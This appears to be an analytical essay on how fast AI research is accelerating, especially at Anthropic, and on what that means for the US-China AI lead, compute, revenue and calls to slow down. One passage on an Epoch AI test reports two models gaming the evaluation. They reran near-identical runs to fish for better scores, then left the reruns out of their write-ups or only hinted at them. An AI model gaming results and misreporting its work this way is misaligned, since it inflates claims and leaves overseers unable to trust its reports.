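The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

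METR compared how fast scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

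*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, AI alone has made the pace about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check that share. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of two in its public risk report in August, but called a higher factor plausible in the private version. METR calculated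 a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

Opinions differ on what the result means. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

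The main rival explanation, proposed by nostalgebraist, is that large-scale reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speedup, so they may not be the cause of Anthropic's later one either. After a one-time boost, Anthropic would keep progressing at a faster rate, but that rate would not keep rising. METR's figures can't yet distinguish the two explanations, because a single change of pace looks much the same under both.

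### A test of unaided AI research

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project without people (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique. It measured their techniques against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

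Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique also made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown, Epoch AI credited it with 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

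Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had descriptions of the method in their training data. They did better but still fell short of the original result, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

This was one task, and a different paper might have suited the models better. The result is also compatible with METR's, because Anthropic's researchers choose the problems and check the results, and agents can double the pace of such a team even if they can't replace it. But a developer can't yet turn spare chips into good research just by running more agents, and someone still has to catch the inflated claims.

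### What a faster leader does to the lag

Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and then double their pace. Their lead a year later depends on when Chinese developers speed up too. The table shows the lead in months of progress at the old pace.

| Chinese developers' pace | Gap after one year | Measured lag | Time to reach the American level of that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubles immediately | 7 months of old progress | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
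| doubles after seven months | 14 | 7 months | 7 months |
| does not change | 19 | 9.5 months | 19 months |

In the middle row, Chinese developers get equally useful research agents as soon as their models reach today's American level. The lag ends at the same number of months as it began, but the capability gap doubles. In the last row, the usual backward-looking measure of the lag rises by only two and a half months, even though Chinese developers would need more than a year and a half to catch up. A stable lag is therefore weak evidence that the lead isn't growing.

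The middle row is probably closest to the effect that better agents alone would have, since strong Chinese coding models are already available. It leaves out the number of agents each side can run, where the American advantage in compute applies in full.

### Does research run short of chips, ideas or data?

Economists would ask whether compute and research labor are substitutes. If they are, a company with plenty of researchers, human or artificial, can get by with fewer experiments. If they are complements, extra researchers soon have to wait for chips. A standard formula for this is:

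output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labor^r)^(1/r)

The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − r). The higher it is, the more easily one input replaces the other. In the illustrative table, compute stays fixed while labor increases.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3-fold | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | no limit |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
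| near 0 | no gain | no gain |

There is little evidence on how well labor can substitute for compute in AI research. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two versions of a formula for this to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The basic version showed that compute and labor were good substitutes. The other version, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, showed that they were strong complements. Four companies are too few to determine which version is right. In July 2026 METR published a note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a newer model of the same problem, used to study when the feedback from AI to AI research could sustain itself.

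Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to estimate the gain in research output. Coding is only part of research, so the gain depends on how well code can replace other work. Under every standard model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful, and colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if output per researcher doubles, research progress may not, because researchers may have to wait for chips.

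If compute and labor are complements in AI research, a tenfold compute advantage stays valuable, because every lab is limited by how many experiments it can run and the leader can run more. But better AI agents soon hit the same limit, so research can't keep accelerating by itself. If compute and labor are good substitutes, better models can speed up research even with a fixed stock of chips. The leader could then keep pulling further ahead, though a follower with strong models and few chips would also benefit.

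A shortage of good ideas would favor China more than a shortage of compute would, because ideas spread through published papers and China has many of the world's AI researchers. Anthropic replies that big ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This fits Anthropic's own experience, but the failures in Epoch AI's test suggest that good judgment is still scarce.

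The effect of data on a compute lead is less clear. Based on an experiment, Patel and Han attributed more of the recent gains in pretraining to better data than to better recipes. A follower can get some of that data through distillation, but developers need chips to write synthetic data or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. If progress came to depend on data from robots and factories, China's manufacturers could give the country an advantage that American data centers couldn't match.

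### The revenue gap

The second way for a lead to compound is through customers. Epoch AI estimates that six leading Chinese companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives the estimates company by company:

| Company | Annualized revenue, about September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
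| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The revenue figures on both sides have flaws, but neither flaw could account for a tenfold gap. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out what AI adds to the companies' advertising and shopping businesses. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, as Epoch AI explains.

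Revenue matters for compute because compute is AI companies' largest cost. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on compute than on everything else combined. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for compute and compute brings in more revenue. According to Todd, frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

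Some Chinese companies are growing even faster from a low base. Z.ai's annualized revenue went from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarizes research by Rhodium Group. But Z.ai kept only about 26% of its revenue after direct costs in the first half of the year, and MiniMax kept 18%, compared with about 65% for Anthropic.

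Open weights are part of the reason. Publishing a model's weights attracts users, but it gives away much of the income that could pay for chips. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash on August 26, other companies began serving it within hours on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. By mid-September, 26 companies were serving it, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. 张 reports that Z.ai's share of the model's traffic there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

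For now, investors make up some of the difference. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan, about $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. The 2026 total is nearly six times their combined annual revenue. They can keep raising this much only while investors remain this optimistic, and the money is of limited use if they can't find chips to buy or rent.

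### What could make the lead fade

Any fixed capability takes less compute to reach over time, whether the lead grows or shrinks. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, in three years a developer will need about 1,200 H100s to reach the same capability. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, about 150 will be enough. Export controls cannot keep a capability from a rival once it takes so little hardware. The lead lasts only at the frontier, where the leader keeps developing new capabilities.

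American companies may also have to slow construction. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. The five companies raised a net $163 billion of debt in those six months, so construction now depends on bond investors continuing to lend.

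China's big companies have the same problem. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI capex to double this year to $139 billion, compared with about $800 billion for American data centers, and then to grow by only 39% in 2027. The Chinese state could step in, but Rhodium Group thinks it would fund chips rather than frontier developers. A general loss of confidence in AI would therefore slow both countries and wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between them.

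Electricity constrains the United States more than China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), calls energy supply and transmission the core constraint on data center expansion outside China. Advanced nuclear, geothermal and storage could ease it, but probably not before the 2030s.

### Could China overtake after 2030?

Some forecasters give China a serious chance of passing the United States after 2030, first in compute and then in models. For that to happen, Chinese companies would need to learn to build the machines that print the finest circuits, which only ASML now sells, and to make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. American companies would also have to run into power shortages that China avoids.

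Even then, overtaking would take years. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, while Nvidia makes about 100 million in 2028. Suppose Huawei makes 15 million in 2030 and doubles its output every year after that. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, Huawei would pass it in 2033. If Nvidia's output grew by half each year, Huawei would not pass it until 2040. China's total stock of compute would take longer to catch up because it would start far behind. These dates leave out other chipmakers on both sides, but they suggest that "after 2030" should be read as well into the 2030s.

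Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's best AI chips, therefore might not help China catch up in compute any sooner.

### What is a lead of some months worth?

A seven-month lead matters little if the next seven months bring only slightly better chatbots, but it could matter a great deal if they bring a system that can take over most AI research or find security flaws faster than anyone can fix them. When progress is twice as fast as before, a seven-month lead also represents as much progress as a 14-month lead used to. So people who expect the acceleration to compound have good reason to care about small leads, though they could still be wrong about how quickly new capabilities turn into military or economic power.

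Those who see a race for adoption judge the two countries quite differently. Goujon and colleagues compare China with a bloc they call the G7+, made up of the G7 countries, the rest of the EU and partners such as South Korea and Taiwan. They rate market scale, share of supply and technology in eight layers:

| Layer | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant |
| Energy | China leads |
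| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | parity |
| Connectivity infrastructure | G7+ slight edge |
| Connected devices | China dominant |
| Digital applications and services | G7+ dominant |

The "parity" for models reflects adoption as well as performance, which may be why it looks better for China than the measured lag does. The table also makes the United States look stronger than it is, because it counts the whole bloc, including Taiwan's factories and South Korea's memory.

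China's government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Goujon and colleagues call these targets vague. They take more seriously the underlying strategy of combining cheap open models with Chinese robots and network equipment, which could make China the standard supplier for factories in developing countries. The strategy's weak point is access to foreign markets. If the G7+ countries shut out Chinese connected technology, China could have too few customers for its factories.

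Chinese companies are winning many users but not yet earning much from them, so adoption figures depend heavily on whether they count use or revenue. The asset manager Evli cites Bloomberg's finding that Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so they are unusually likely to pick cheap ones. By revenue, the Chinese share is closer to 10%.

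A compute lead is less decisive in this kind of race, but it still matters because companies need chips every day to run AI agents. Small open models reduce that need, but whoever has the most compute still has an advantage on the hardest tasks.

### Can the leader afford to slow down?

Some American developers now want to move more slowly. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's staff were inside the company at the time and found that its pace had doubled. There are grounds for his concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was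 low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

How much slowing the United States can afford depends partly on the length of its lead. If American developers start seven months ahead and Chinese developers keep their present pace, then:

- a complete American stop uses up the lead in seven months;
- half speed uses it up in 14 months;
- three-quarters speed uses it up in 28 months.

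Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run would shorten a US lead of about 30 weeks by a fifth if no American developer made progress during that time, and by less if other work continued.

A developer with more compute gives up less by slowing down. In Tadepalli's model, ten times the research compute makes software progress about 2.8 times as fast. A leader with that advantage could drop to about 36% of full speed and still match a follower working alone. It could also move chips from capability research to safety work or paying customers, keep earning money, and switch them back if a rival got too close. A developer whose lead depended on secrets can't rebuild it that quickly once they have leaked.

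Chinese developers, however, have kept up with much better-equipped American rivals partly by learning from their models and papers, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. If imitation explains most of their speed, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer than the list suggests. The list is about right if they mostly do their own research. Nobody has measured how much of their speed comes from imitation.

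The greater obstacle to a slowdown is probably competition among American developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to one another than to any Chinese company, so one that slowed down alone would lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. A joint slowdown would need a way to check that everyone was complying, such as the audited reports on compute use that Larsen and Dean propose. METR's visit to Anthropic shows how hard checking could be, because the evidence that best reveals a developer's pace is also the evidence the developer least wants its competitors to see.
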